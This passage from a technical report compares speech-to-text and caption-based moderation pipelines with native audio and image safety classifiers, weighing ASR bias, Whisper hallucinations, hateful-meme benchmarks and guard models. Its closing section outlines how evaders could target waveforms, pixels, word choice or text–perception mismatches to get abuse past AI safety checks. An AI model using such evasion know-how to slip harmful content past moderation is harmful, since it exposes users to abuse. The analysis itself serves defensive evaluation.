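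The share matters because it limits what a text path can catch. If a fraction v of violations rests on sound alone, a text classifier with perfect transcripts can reach a recall of at most 1 − v, unless it flags some of those clips by luck. Take 10,000 clips of which 300 are harmful, and add a voice detector that catches 90 percent of voice-only violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless clips (both rates are invented):

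| Voice-only share of violations (%) | Extra violations caught | Harmless clips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 97 |
| 10 | 27 | 97 |
| 30 | 81 | 97 |

More than nine in ten of these flags would be wrong at 3 percent, but nearly half would be right at 30 percent, and many operators would then want the detector.

The share of violations that depend on tone will differ between platforms and between rules. A rule against harassment may depend heavily on tone, but few services are likely to ban sarcasm or a frightening voice. According to PC Gamer's *Humans still surpass machines*, Roblox's Kiran Bhat said in a conference talk that deciding whether speech is toxic requires its tone and intensity as well as its words. Bhat runs such a system, so the view is informed, but the reported remark doesn't include a proportion.

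A platform could measure how often harm lies in the voice rather than the words by drawing clips at random from its traffic, without filtering them by transcript or user report. One group of moderators would read accurate transcripts and another would listen, both with the same rule and context. People should make the transcripts, because errors in machine transcripts could be mistaken for the effect of losing tone. A second group of listeners would show how often moderators disagree even when they hear the same audio, so that the platform doesn't count this disagreement as harm in the voice. The platform should also count the clips that readers flag and listeners clear, since listening can prevent false accusations.

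Costa-jussà and colleagues asked annotators who found a clip toxic whether it involved an aggressive tone or a raised voice. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* recommends that annotators judge mainly from the audio, because many clips that had seemed ambiguous became clearer once the team considered the recording.

The main obstacle is the number of clips that moderators would have to review. If 3 percent of clips are harmful and the harm is evident only in the voice in 3 percent of those, they would have to review about 110,000 random clips to find 100 examples. Large platforms and their suppliers have enough recordings to do this. Modulate has already worked with Rockstar Games to study 20,000 players using ToxMod's scores for angry speech, so it could start with clips that sound angry but have harmless transcripts, then sample the rest more lightly.

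## What transcription errors do to the verdict, and to whom

Word error rate counts every word equally, so it is a poor guide to a verdict that depends on a single word. If ten words in a 1,000-word recording are harmful and the recogniser gets 20 words wrong, its errors could include all ten harmful words or none of them.

It is more useful to split the pipeline's recall into three factors:

R = w × k × c

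Here w is the share of violations in which the harm is in the words, k is the chance that the key words survive transcription, and c is the text classifier's recall when they do. If each is 0.9 (an invented figure), the pipeline's recall R is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. Out of 300 harmful clips, 30 would be harmful only in their sound, the recogniser would lose the key words in 27 more, and the classifier would miss another 24. The pipeline would catch the other 219. Raising any one factor to 1 would increase recall only to 0.81.

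The formula ignores cases where the classifier catches harm despite a transcription error, for example by recognising a threat from the surrounding words. Training on noisy transcripts makes such catches more likely. The formula also covers only missed harm, but a recogniser can write a harmful word that nobody said, and the speaker then gets the blame.

An operator can't work out k from the word error rate, because Whisper probably loses slurs, slang and names more often than other words. These words are rarer than most, and Whisper's decoder is a language model that favours likely sentences. If every word had the same chance e of being lost and the harm depended on n words, k would be (1 − e)ⁿ, or 94 percent for three words at a 2 percent error rate.

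The error rate is a better guide to lost accuracy when the task is to identify a sentence's topic or intent. In *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech*, the more errors a recogniser made on the German test sets, the more accuracy the text models lost, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.98.

### A text judge with slightly wrong transcripts

*LALM-as-a-Judge*, a benchmark by Amir Ivry and Shinji Watanabe, tests how small transcription errors affect a safety verdict. They started with 100 harmless synthetic dialogues of three to ten turns. GPT-4o rewrote one turn at a time to add harm, across eight categories and five severity levels, and a speech synthesiser read the new turn aloud. This produced 24,000 dialogues, each with one harmful turn. Five people checked a sample of 160 dialogues. On average, they marked 97 percent of the harmful ones as unsafe, but also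 15 percent of the harmless ones.

Each judge scores a dialogue from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The benchmark's main measure is

Sensitivity = min (s₀ − sᵢ), for i = 1 to 5

where s₀ is the average score of the harmless dialogues and sᵢ is the average at severity level i. If harmless dialogues averaged 0.80 and the five levels averaged 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, sensitivity would be 0.20. It measures how far the score drops at the level the judge notices least, so it isn't the same as recall. A second measure, which Ivry and Watanabe call specificity, is the share of the ten pairs of severity levels that the judge puts in the right order.

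The main comparison uses the full set of dialogues. Llama 3.1 accepts only text, while the other three judges are audio-language models of similar size:

| Judge | Input | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Correct transcript | 0.457 |
| Llama 3.1 | Whisper-Large transcript | 0.282 |
| Llama 3.1 | Whisper-Base transcript | 0.288 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Audio and correct transcript | 0.280 |
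| Audio Flamingo 3 | Audio only | 0.154 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Audio and correct transcript | 0.231 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Correct transcript | 0.229 |
| MERaLiON | Audio only | 0.229 |

Whisper-Large got fewer than 2 percent of the words wrong, but using its transcripts reduced Llama's sensitivity by more than a third. Llama still matched the best audio-language model working from correct transcripts. Flamingo did slightly better with Whisper-Base transcripts, at 0.294, but the margins of error are too wide for the order to mean much. Replacing the text judge with one of these audio models would not have recovered the sensitivity lost to transcription.

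Audio helped more with ranking severity than with sensitivity. Judges that received audio, with or without a transcript, generally ordered the severity levels better than judges that received only a transcript. For hate, specificity was about 0.71 with both inputs and 0.54 with the transcript alone. Llama's sensitivity also depended heavily on whether the harmful turn came first or last in the dialogue.

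Misheard words seem unlikely to account for the whole 38 percent drop in Llama's sensitivity. Ivry and Watanabe attribute the drop to the small number of words that carry the harm, since a single error can erase the evidence. That must happen sometimes, but for it to explain the whole drop, about 38 percent of harmful turns would have to lose all their apparent harm. Whisper-Large made 1.95 errors per 100 words in harmful turns, so those turns would need to average at least 20 words, with every error in a different turn and every error erasing the harm. Whisper-Base made 2.7 times as many errors in the harmful turns, yet Llama's sensitivity was no lower.

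The prompt may explain part of the difference. Ivry and Watanabe chose whichever of five prompts gave the highest sensitivity for each judge and input. Llama did best with a basic prompt on correct transcripts, but on Whisper's transcripts it did best with one that told it to score a typical dialogue at about 0.75. Using the basic prompt throughout would probably have made the fall in sensitivity at least as large, but using the other prompt throughout could have made it much smaller.

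They also compared six audio-language models and ran further tests of transcript errors, but they don't specify which dialogues they used for either. These scores can't be compared with those in the main comparison, because the same judges get very different scores in the two. For example, Flamingo's sensitivity with both inputs is 0.048 instead of 0.280. In the further tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash's sensitivity fell from 0.080 with correct transcripts to 0.015 with Whisper-Large's. Adding the audio didn't restore its sensitivity, but did help it keep the severity levels in order. MiniCPM-o's sensitivity rose from −0.127 to 0.226. Losing key words can't explain an improvement, so some judges must be reacting to other differences between the transcripts.

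Ivry and Watanabe also tested whether the judges respond to delivery at all. They reversed the sound in 160-millisecond stretches, which makes the words unintelligible but preserves the timing and the rise and fall in loudness. Delivery still affected some scores, so the judges weren't using the audio only to pick up words. But delivery lowered MERaLiON's sensitivity by 0.055 with normal audio and 0.088 with masked audio, and made almost no difference to the sensitivity of Flamingo or Qwen2-Audio.

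All the speech in the benchmark was synthetic and in English, with few of the interruptions, accents and noises of real conversation, so real voice chat would produce many more transcription errors. GPT-4o made harmless turns harmful by rewriting the words, and the synthesiser modelled each new turn on the recording of the harmless one, so the voice may have conveyed little of the harm for audio models to detect.

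### False positives when speech mentions a group

Text classifiers often mistake a mention of a social group for an attack on it. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, a study led by Samuel Bell at Meta, tested whether access to the audio reduces this problem. Three annotators per language relabelled 1,954 English and Spanish clips from the MuTox test set, marking whether each clip was toxic and which groups it mentioned. They also corrected the machine transcripts, which were wrong in 21 percent of clips.

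They compared four classifiers and set their thresholds to give similar precision on a separate set of clips:

| Classifier | Training data | Input when in use | False positive rate when a clip mentions a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETOX | None (word list) | Transcript | High, and rises further |
| Detoxify | Text | Transcript | Low, and falls |
| MuTox-ASR | Text and speech | Transcript | Rises |
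| MuTox | Text and speech | Transcript and audio | Low, and falls |

The last two classifiers had the same joint training, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of the audio. MuTox-ASR wrongly flagged clips that mentioned Muslims more often than clips that mentioned no group, while MuTox wrongly flagged none of the clips that mentioned Muslims. Using the audio also reduced, but did not eliminate, the excess false positives on clips that mentioned Black or white people.

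However, MuTox had the lowest F1 of the four despite much higher precision than MuTox-ASR, so it must have missed more toxic clips than MuTox-ASR did. A classifier that flags fewer clips will also produce fewer false positives, and a fairer comparison would have set both to the same recall. Flagging fewer clips doesn't easily explain why MuTox's false positive rate fell when a clip mentioned a group while MuTox-ASR's rose, so the audio may well have helped. But Detoxify also had few false positives without using audio, so an operator who wants to reduce this bias may only need a better text classifier.

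Bell and colleagues then reran the text classifiers on the corrected transcripts. F1 improved slightly, but the false positive rate on clips that mentioned groups barely changed. The bias therefore came from the classifiers, not the recogniser. The small gain in F1 also suggests that most transcription errors didn't affect the words that mattered, even though one transcript in five had a mistake. Bell and colleagues ran no significance tests and caution that better transcription might help more in languages that recognisers handle badly.

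Their study is about the people a speaker mentions. The recogniser's mistakes depend on who is speaking, and the evidence of unequal treatment is much stronger for speakers than for the people they mention.

### Whose words the recogniser gets wrong

A 2020 study led by Allison Koenecke tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) recounts that the gap was just as large when the speakers used identical phrases, so Koenecke and her colleagues attributed it to how the systems processed the sound.

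Recognisers have improved greatly since then, but a gap remains. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of prompts. All nine made the most errors on Black speakers, and the difference from white speakers was statistically clear for all but Whisper-large-v3.

The recall formula gives a rough idea of what these gaps could mean for moderation. The last two columns below assume that harm depends on one word, that the recogniser loses this word as often as any other, and that w and c are both 0.9:

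| Recogniser | Error rate, Black speakers (%) | Error rate, white speakers (%) | Implied recall, Black speakers (%) | Implied recall, white speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five commercial systems, 2020 | 35 | 19 | 53 | 66 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2 | 9.4 | 73 | 73 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1 | 7.6 | 71 | 75 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5 | 2.8 | 74 | 79 |

The first row comes from spontaneous interviews and the others from read prompts, so the table exaggerates the progress since 2020. A small gap between groups also isn't enough to recommend a recogniser. Whisper's error rates for the two groups are almost equal, but Qwen3-ASR makes fewer errors for both.

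Missed abuse mainly harms its targets, while a harmless remark that the recogniser transcribes as a slur harms the speaker. Where people mostly talk with others who share their dialect, the same community suffers both harms. Text classifiers can add to the harm to speakers. Earlier research cited by Bell and colleagues found that many of these classifiers are more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

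Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, give direct evidence that an average can hide the loss of a particular word. They ran five recognisers on 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers and examined two regular features of the dialect: dropping the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" sounds like "tes", and leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy".

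Leaving out the verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance. Dropping the consonant mostly affected whether the recogniser got that one word right and had little effect on the overall rate, so it would barely show up in a word error rate. When both features occurred together, their effects added up but didn't clearly multiply. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall but didn't consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

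The models were small or old, including the smallest English version of Whisper, and the study had no white comparison group. Mojarad and Tang also identified the dropped consonants with software that agreed only weakly with human annotators. The measured size of the effect is therefore uncertain.

Other groups also face higher error rates. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports average error rates of 15 percent for white speakers in the Pacific Northwest, 20 percent for African Americans, 21 percent for members of the Yakama Nation and 23 percent for Chicano and Chicana speakers. But the study had only four speakers per group, reading word lists to commercial systems from 2022, so it is weak evidence about current products.

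Accents cause a similar problem, which newer models don't reliably solve. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. For each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points. It shrank significantly over time in only two sets, and in one of those it widened again with the most recent models. Choosing the worst accent makes the gaps look large, and most of the speech was scripted.

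Metzger and colleagues also found that a newer recogniser can be far worse for some speakers. On one set of sentences, the error rate for speakers whose first language was Nkore, from Uganda, rose by 65 points between a version of Whisper and Meta's MMS, the next model in the study's series. Engineers who replace a pipeline's recogniser need to test the new one on their own users' accents, because accuracy may improve on average while falling sharply for a minority of speakers.

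### Words that nobody said

Recognisers can also invent text. In 2024, another study led by Koenecke ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech by people with and without the language disorder aphasia, through Whisper. According to the summary in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026), about 1 percent of transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38 percent of these inventions were harmful, for instance by describing violence. Speakers who paused for longer, which is common in aphasia, had more invented text in their transcripts.

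If voice chat had the same rates, 10,000 clips would produce about 38 harmful inventions. That is sizable compared with the roughly 100 clips that a native classifier with a 1 percent false positive rate would wrongly flag. A text classifier wouldn't flag all of the inventions, though, since some of the harmful ones contained false implications of authority or made-up associations, which most platforms don't prohibit.

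Invented text is much more common when a recording has no speech. Zolkepli tested Whisper-large-v3 on audio for which the correct transcript is blank. The model wrote words for 62 percent of 42 clips of quiet room noise, 97 percent of 600 music clips and 90 percent of 1,168 clips of other sounds. An earlier study, which *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites, found text in the transcripts of 40.3 percent of non-speech clips. These rates vary widely with the sounds, the settings and whether a lone full stop counts as text. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) also found that invented text became noticeably more common in files longer than 30 seconds, the length Whisper processes at one time.

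Much of this text is harmless, such as "thank you for watching", and would pass a safety check. An operator can also run a speech detector first and skip clips without speech. Pauses within a conversation are harder to handle, and they affect some speakers more than others. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence equal to 25 percent of a recording's length, the error rate of Whisper's small version quadrupled for African accents but barely changed for Canadian ones.

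Whisper-large-v3 added words that were not spoken, even in normal recordings of Indian-accented English. Its error rate was 19.0 percent for these speakers and 7.5 percent for speakers with American accents. The smaller medium version had an error rate of 13.2 percent for the Indian-accented speakers. Added words made up about half of large-v3's errors on their recordings. Most were repetitions or grammatical filler, but about 9 percent changed the meaning, as when "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". The newer models that combine an audio encoder with a pretrained language model added far fewer words to the same recordings.

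Training a speech recogniser to output no text for non-speech audio can make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training data. It produced words for only 9 percent of non-speech clips, but it recovered just 41 percent of spoken phrases, compared with 70 percent for Whisper-large-v3. In moderation, that would prevent some false accusations but cause some abuse to be missed.

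Zolkepli got better results by training on both silence or noise paired with a blank transcript and synthetic recordings of phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best model wrote words for 2.4 percent of the room-noise clips instead of 62 percent, and recovered 83 percent of spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 48 percent of the real recordings without voices, down from nearly 100 percent.

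### How to compare the two designs fairly

A native classifier doesn't need a correct transcript, but it can still get words wrong. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives examples of noisy commands that Whisper garbled but a speech model interpreted correctly. In another example, the speech model interpreted the request correctly except that it replaced "rap" with "rock", while the pipeline got the word right. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, pipelines did better than audio-language models in background noise. Bell and colleagues cite research that found biases by accent, age and nationality in speech encoders, so removing the transcript doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

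Researchers would need to train both designs on the same labelled clips and test them on natural speech to settle which makes fewer mistakes, and for whom. Luo and colleagues came closest with their Mandarin dataset, but they chose almost all the clips with a text classifier, and the sound and transcript encoders they compared differed in their earlier training. Their transcript encoder was the best at recognising clips that annotators had labelled as threatening in tone, although there were only about 560 of these.

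A better test would use clips drawn at random from real conversations and labelled by people who listened to them. Researchers would then use these labels to train three classifiers, one on machine transcripts, one on human transcripts and one on audio. The difference between the first two would measure the effect of transcription errors, and the difference between the last two would show whether the sound adds anything once the words are right. The models should be similar in size and, where possible, built on the same language model. Researchers should also run a version in which each design can use any extra training data, because the large supply of labelled text is a real advantage of the pipeline.

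They would need to report recall separately for each dialect and accent, with every system set to the same false positive rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between recalls of 74 and 79 percent, like the one implied above for Qwen3-ASR, they would need about 1,100 harmful clips from each group. If 3 percent of clips are harmful, that means labelling about 37,000 randomly sampled clips per group.

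## How the choice differs for images and memes

Two careful people who transcribe the same clip will write nearly the same words, so engineers can count a speech recogniser's mistakes. They can check OCR the same way, but OCR captures only the text in an image and omits the scene behind it. A caption describes the scene, but more than one caption can be correct. "A bridge over a river in the evening" and "a high bridge with a low railing" could both accurately describe the same photograph. The captioning model selects the details, often without any information about which ones matter for the safety check.

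If most violations in voice chat are in the words, a speech recogniser alone gives a text classifier most of the evidence. OCR extracts nothing from a photograph without lettering, so a pipeline also needs a captioner or an object detector to cover such images. Both are vision models, so an operator who moderates photographs will run a vision model in either design. The operator chooses whether that model describes the image for a text classifier to judge or classifies the image itself.

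### A harmless sentence on a harmless picture

The bridge meme sent to an unhappy teenager becomes harmless if either the picture or the words change:

| | A high bridge | A football stadium |
|---|---|---|
| "This is where you belong" | Urges suicide | Welcomes a fan |
| "Open again from Monday" | Reports the end of roadworks | Reports the end of building work |

A text classifier that receives only the OCR output must give both memes in a row the same verdict, so if it flags the bridge meme, it also flags the stadium meme. An image classifier that can't read must likewise give both memes in a column the same verdict.

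Adding a caption solves this only if the caption mentions the bridge and the text classifier connects the bridge with suicide. The caption may also need to convey the bridge's height, because the same words over a footbridge across a stream would suggest a walk. Neither design can detect from the image that the recipient is unhappy, so the platform would have to provide that information separately.

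Captions preserve the meaning of some memes better than others. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) gives the example of "love the way you smell today", which becomes hateful over a picture of a skunk. Almost any caption would mention the skunk. In another example, the word "blast" means fun over a photograph of a party but becomes a racist joke about explosions over a man in traditional attire. A caption such as "a man standing outdoors" would leave out the attire, which is what makes the joke hateful.

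Facebook's AI researchers presented a benchmark for this problem in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020). For many of the hateful memes, they added a "benign confounder", a harmless meme that differs only in its picture or only in its words. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) reports that of every 100 memes, 40 are hateful only when the picture and words are combined, and 10 have one part that is hateful on its own, nearly always the words. Another 20 are benign confounders with the same words as a hateful meme, 20 are benign confounders with the same picture, and 10 are unrelated harmless memes.

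A text-only classifier could get at most 80 of those 100 memes right, because it would have to misjudge one meme in each of the 20 pairs with identical words. This assumes that each benign twin has its own hateful partner.

Models of the time did much worse than people. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020), which placed third among 3,173 participants in Facebook's contest, cites 64.73 percent for the best earlier methods. Models have since improved, and using both the picture and the words still helps. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection of Hateful and Propagandistic Memes* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.80 on the benchmark for a model that reasons over both together, compared with 0.53 for the best classifier that used only one.

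The gap was smaller on ArMeme, a dataset of Arabic memes for propaganda research, where the scores were 0.61 and 0.51. Text-only classifiers averaged 0.48 and image-only classifiers 0.27, so most of the evidence was in the text.

These results count against a pipeline that relies on OCR alone. They say little about captions, which restore part of the picture.

### How much a caption keeps

The best measurement of captioning losses comes from video. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UNIVID*, describe a captioning model that ByteDance built for moderation. Their test set has 17,210 videos, two-thirds of which break a rule. People corrected a reference caption for each video, and Gemini 2.5 Pro split the captions into separate events, such as three men riding together on one motorcycle. Gemini then judged how many of those events appeared in each model's own caption, which could be up to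 150 words long. The table gives the percentage of rule-breaking events that the captions mentioned:

| Captioning model | All categories | Violence | Sexual abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 63.8 | 44.3 |
| UNIVID-7B | 54.3 | 56.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 45.9 | 17.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 13.0 | 17.8 | 6.9 |

Even the best captions left out nearly half of the violating events. A text classifier can still flag a video if the caption mentions just one of several violations. If a video has two such events and the caption has an independent 54.3 percent chance of mentioning each, it has a 79 percent chance of mentioning at least one. A still image has less to describe than a video, so its caption may omit less. Gemini's own score may be too high, because Gemini helped to define the events and then judged the answers.

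UNIVID-7B and LLaVA-OneVision have similar architectures, so the large gap between them probably comes from training. Yang and colleagues trained UNIVID on captions that annotators had corrected and linked to the platform's rules. A captioner trained this way can keep far more of the relevant evidence than a good general-purpose captioner.

Commercial captioners also sometimes refuse to describe harmful material. Yang and colleagues report refusals in 12.9 percent of cases. These refusals left the caption empty and partly explain GPT-4.1's low score. A text classifier would pass an empty caption, so operators should flag refusals for review.

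ByteDance's early filter combines captions with OCR text, the video's title and the outputs of small models for particular rules. The model that makes the main enforcement decision then receives video frames and text. In a simulation, adding UNIVID's output to the early filter raised its recall from 72.3 to 78.2 percent at a fixed precision of 65 percent. This supports using captions as extra evidence in a system that also uses the pixels.

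*SafeCap* (2026) deals with the same weakness in AI assistants. An earlier defence called ECSO converts a risky image into a description relevant to the user's question, so that the assistant can apply safety rules it learned from text. It can fail if the description omits a dangerous object or visible text. SafeCap uses reinforcement learning to train the assistant to mention such details before it answers. For one 4-billion-parameter model, the average safety score with captioning rose by 19.0 points, while general visual ability hardly changed.

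Better captions also make the two designs more similar. The system in *MEMEWEAVER* (2026), which detects sexist memes, can use a multimodal language model to interpret a meme as well as describe it. It adds the result to the OCR text and also passes the whole picture to an image encoder. If an interpretation reads "the meme tells the viewer to jump", the captioner has already done the difficult interpretation, and the text classifier only has to recognise the result. The captioner then needs the same understanding as a native guard. The operator still gets text that people can read and other classifiers can reuse, but no longer avoids the difficult visual task.

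### Comparing captions with the picture itself

The cleanest comparison would test the same model twice, once with the meme and once with only a caption and the OCR text. The most recent test that comes close is *MemeTAG* (September 2026), which adds descriptive keywords, or tags, to a meme's picture and text. OpenAI's o3-mini, given only the text and tags, beat Mistral Small, which was given the picture as well. Mistral Small's best F1 was 53.6 percent.

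That result shows that a strong text model with a short description can beat a weaker model that has the image. But the two models differ in much more than their input, so the description may not be as good as the image. The results within each model favour keeping the image, since GPT-4o and Mistral Small both did best with the image, text and tags together. GPT-4o reached 66.4 percent with all three.

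Tags are also shorter than captions, and none of these three general models is a dedicated guard. The comparison therefore does not show how a good caption pipeline would perform against a vision-language guard on the same memes.

*Small Cues, Big Consequences* (September 2026) tested leading general-purpose multimodal models on 354 memes from a collection called HarMeme, giving each model the picture and the text but no special training. The paper concludes that these models still don't fully solve the task. It argues for a smaller model trained specifically on memes, and proposes one.

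### KidsNanny's object labels

A pipeline can pass on even less of the picture than a caption does. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a child-safety system from Vartit Technology that uses object labels instead. An image classifier first estimates whether the picture is safe, and a detector lists the objects in it. If the picture seems unsafe or doubtful, or contains lettering, OCR extracts the words, and a 7-billion-parameter language model receives them with the object labels but no pixels. The model then returns a verdict with an explanation.

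This combined design puts a native classifier in front of a text stage. For the bridge meme, the language model might receive only "bridge" and "This is where you belong", and would have to infer the rest.

Panchal and colleagues tested the system on 1,054 images from the sexual category of UnsafeBench, a benchmark with about 10,000 images in 11 categories of harm. They compared it with two vision-language guards, LlavaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma 2. They also picked out 44 images in which the harm, if any, was mainly in the lettering. The counts in the last two columns follow from the published recall and precision:

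| System | Accuracy on all 1,054 images (%) | Harmful lettering caught (of 25) | Harmless lettering flagged (of 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny | 81.4 | 25 | 8 |
| LlavaGuard | 80.4 | 14 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 64.8 | 21 | 14 |

KidsNanny classified only about 11 more images correctly than LlavaGuard on the full set, but it was also much faster. ShieldGemma 2 was no more accurate than flagging every image, which would be correct for the 683 of 1,054 images that are harmful.

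KidsNanny caught all 25 images with harmful lettering (100 percent recall), while ShieldGemma 2 caught 21 (84 percent) and LlavaGuard caught 14 (56 percent). KidsNanny's four-image lead over ShieldGemma 2 could be chance. If two equally good systems disagreed on four images, the same system would be right on all four about one time in eight. Its 11-image lead over LlavaGuard is much harder to attribute to chance. KidsNanny also wrongly flagged eight of the 19 harmless images, a false positive rate of 42 percent.

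OCR is also unlikely to be the reason for this result. The visual stage alone scored 80.3 percent on the full set and caught 608 of the 683 harmful images. Adding the text stage raised the number caught to 610 and removed ten false positives. The 25 images with harmful lettering are among those 683, so the visual stage had probably caught at least 23 of them already. It could have caught fewer only if the text stage also overturned some correct flags on other images. Panchal and colleagues didn't report the visual stage's results on the 44 images, which would show how much OCR added.

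They acknowledge a conflict of interest because they built the system, chose the subsets and ran the tests. The system is proprietary, and they withhold its components and training data, so nobody else can reproduce the result. They also note that ShieldGemma 2's developers had excluded harm that arises from an image and its text together, so the tests fell partly outside that model's intended task.

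### Guard models with only the pixels

*SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, compares fifteen models on images without any accompanying text. Any lettering reaches the model only as pixels. The table gives F1 for six of the models on four of the six test sets:

| Model | Weapons | Violence | Hateful Memes | UnsafeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.0025 | 0.188 | 0.650 | 0.432 |
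| Llama Guard 4 | 0.663 | 0.672 | 0.674 | 0.485 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.916 | 0.991 | 0.659 | 0.578 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.903 | 0.852 | 0.868 | 0.842 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.868 | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.543 |
| SingGuard-8B | 0.972 | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.788 |

Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision almost completely failed to detect weapons, with an F1 of 0.0025. If it raised no false alarms, it caught about one weapon image in 800.

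The architecture can't explain why Llama Guard 3 Vision fails to flag the weapon, since the other fourteen models also classify pixels and scored between 0.66 and 0.98 on the same images. More or better training examples could plausibly fix the failure because the weapon is in the model's input, whereas no amount of training would fix an OCR-only pipeline that discards the scene.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) support the training explanation in *ProGuard*, arguing that guards such as Llama Guard 3 Vision, Llama Guard 4 and GuardReasoner-VL learned from data and risk categories that lean towards text. For their own guard, they collected roughly equal numbers of text, image and text-with-image examples, about 87,000 in total. But GuardReasoner-VL scored 0.903 on weapons despite the imbalance they describe, so a shortage of images can't be the full explanation. The policy may matter too, because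 a photograph of a rifle with no request attached may not break the rules of a guard that Meta designed for conversations.

All fifteen models scored lower on UnsafeBench than on Hateful Memes, although the Ant Group team describes Hateful Memes as the hardest set for every model. Memes were still difficult for several guards. Half of the memes in the standard Hateful Memes test set are hateful, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.667. If the team used that set, Llama Guard 3 Vision, Llama Guard 4 and LlavaGuard did about as well as flagging everything would. GPT-5.1 and GuardReasoner-VL did far better without a separate OCR step, so a native model can read a meme's words and relate them to the picture.

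SingGuard's developers trained it on the training portions of some of the datasets they tested it on, which raises its scores. Still, the effect of safety training looks large. SingGuard-8B averaged 0.910 over the six image datasets, while Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of the same size, averaged 0.715.

SingGuard also lets operators revise a written policy without retraining a vision model, which weakens one argument for pipelines. It takes the current rules in plain language with each image and checks the image against them. When the team changed the rules during testing, SingGuard gave the right verdict 74.2 percent of the time, compared with 64.7 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B. An operator could add a rule this way, but the model would probably often misapply it.

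### Hate in images and OpenAI's moderation model

OpenAI's free moderation model checks for hate and harassment only in text, a limit developers could easily overlook. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* described image support for only some categories at launch in 2024, and OpenAI's developer guide still listed hate and harassment as text-only in late November 2026.

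In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) submitted all 11,605 memes from the Hateful Memes benchmark as images, with no separate text. The model flagged 1,337 of them, or 11.5 percent. Those flags must have come from categories such as violence or sexual content, since the model doesn't check images for hate. The researchers used the result as a baseline for their tests of altered images. They didn't compare the flags with the benchmark's labels, so the 11.5 percent is not a recall figure.

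This gap doesn't come from the architecture either. OpenAI says the moderation model is built on GPT-4o, which can classify memes when prompted, as it did in *MemeTAG*. OpenAI would presumably have to train and test the moderation model for hate in images before offering that category.

For now, OCR would let the model check a slur printed across a photograph, but the compliment over the skunk would still pass. In the Hateful Memes test set, only a fifth of hateful memes are hateful in the text or image alone, so OCR would properly cover about that share. Its coverage could well be higher on an ordinary platform, because the benchmark deliberately includes many memes that need both parts. For the remaining memes, a developer would have to submit a caption as well or add a vision-language guard that covers hate. The bridge meme differs because it falls under self-harm, which the model does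 check in images.

Developers also need to distinguish a low score from a check that never happened. OpenAI's sample result for a frame of a war film lists the inputs that each category's score applies to. The lists for hate and harassment are empty, so a program can detect that the model didn't check the image for them. For the categories that do cover images, developers will have to measure accuracy themselves, because the figures OpenAI published in June 2026 are for text only.

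## How each design holds up under deliberate evasion

People who want to get abuse past a safety check can keep changing it until it passes. Their main constraint is that the audience, whether another player, a reader or an AI assistant, must still understand it.

### What an evader can attack

An evader can attack either of a pipeline's two models, the one that converts the audio or image to text or the one that classifies the text. An evader can also exploit any difference between that text and what the audience perceives. A native classifier uses no intermediate text, but its input is large and continuous. A few seconds of speech contain tens of thousands of numbers, and an evader can change all of them slightly.

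| Target | Pipeline | Native classifier | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform or pixels | Yes, through the conversion step | Yes | Yes, through both paths |
| Choice of words | Yes | Yes, where it judges words | Yes |
| Mismatch between the extracted text and what the audience perceives | Yes | No | Yes, in the text path |
| Rule that merges the scores | No | No | Yes |

Conversion does make some small alterations harmless. Let x be a recording, δ an alteration, T the recogniser and g the text classifier. Then

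g(T(x + δ)) = g(T(x)) whenever T(x + δ) = T(x)

In a transcribe-then-moderate pipeline, an alteration that leaves the transcript unchanged can't change the verdict. A native classifier doesn't have this guarantee, since any change to the waveform may move its score a little. But speech recognisers, OCR systems and captioners are usually neural networks too, so an evader can still target the waveform or pixels by looking for an alteration that changes the text.

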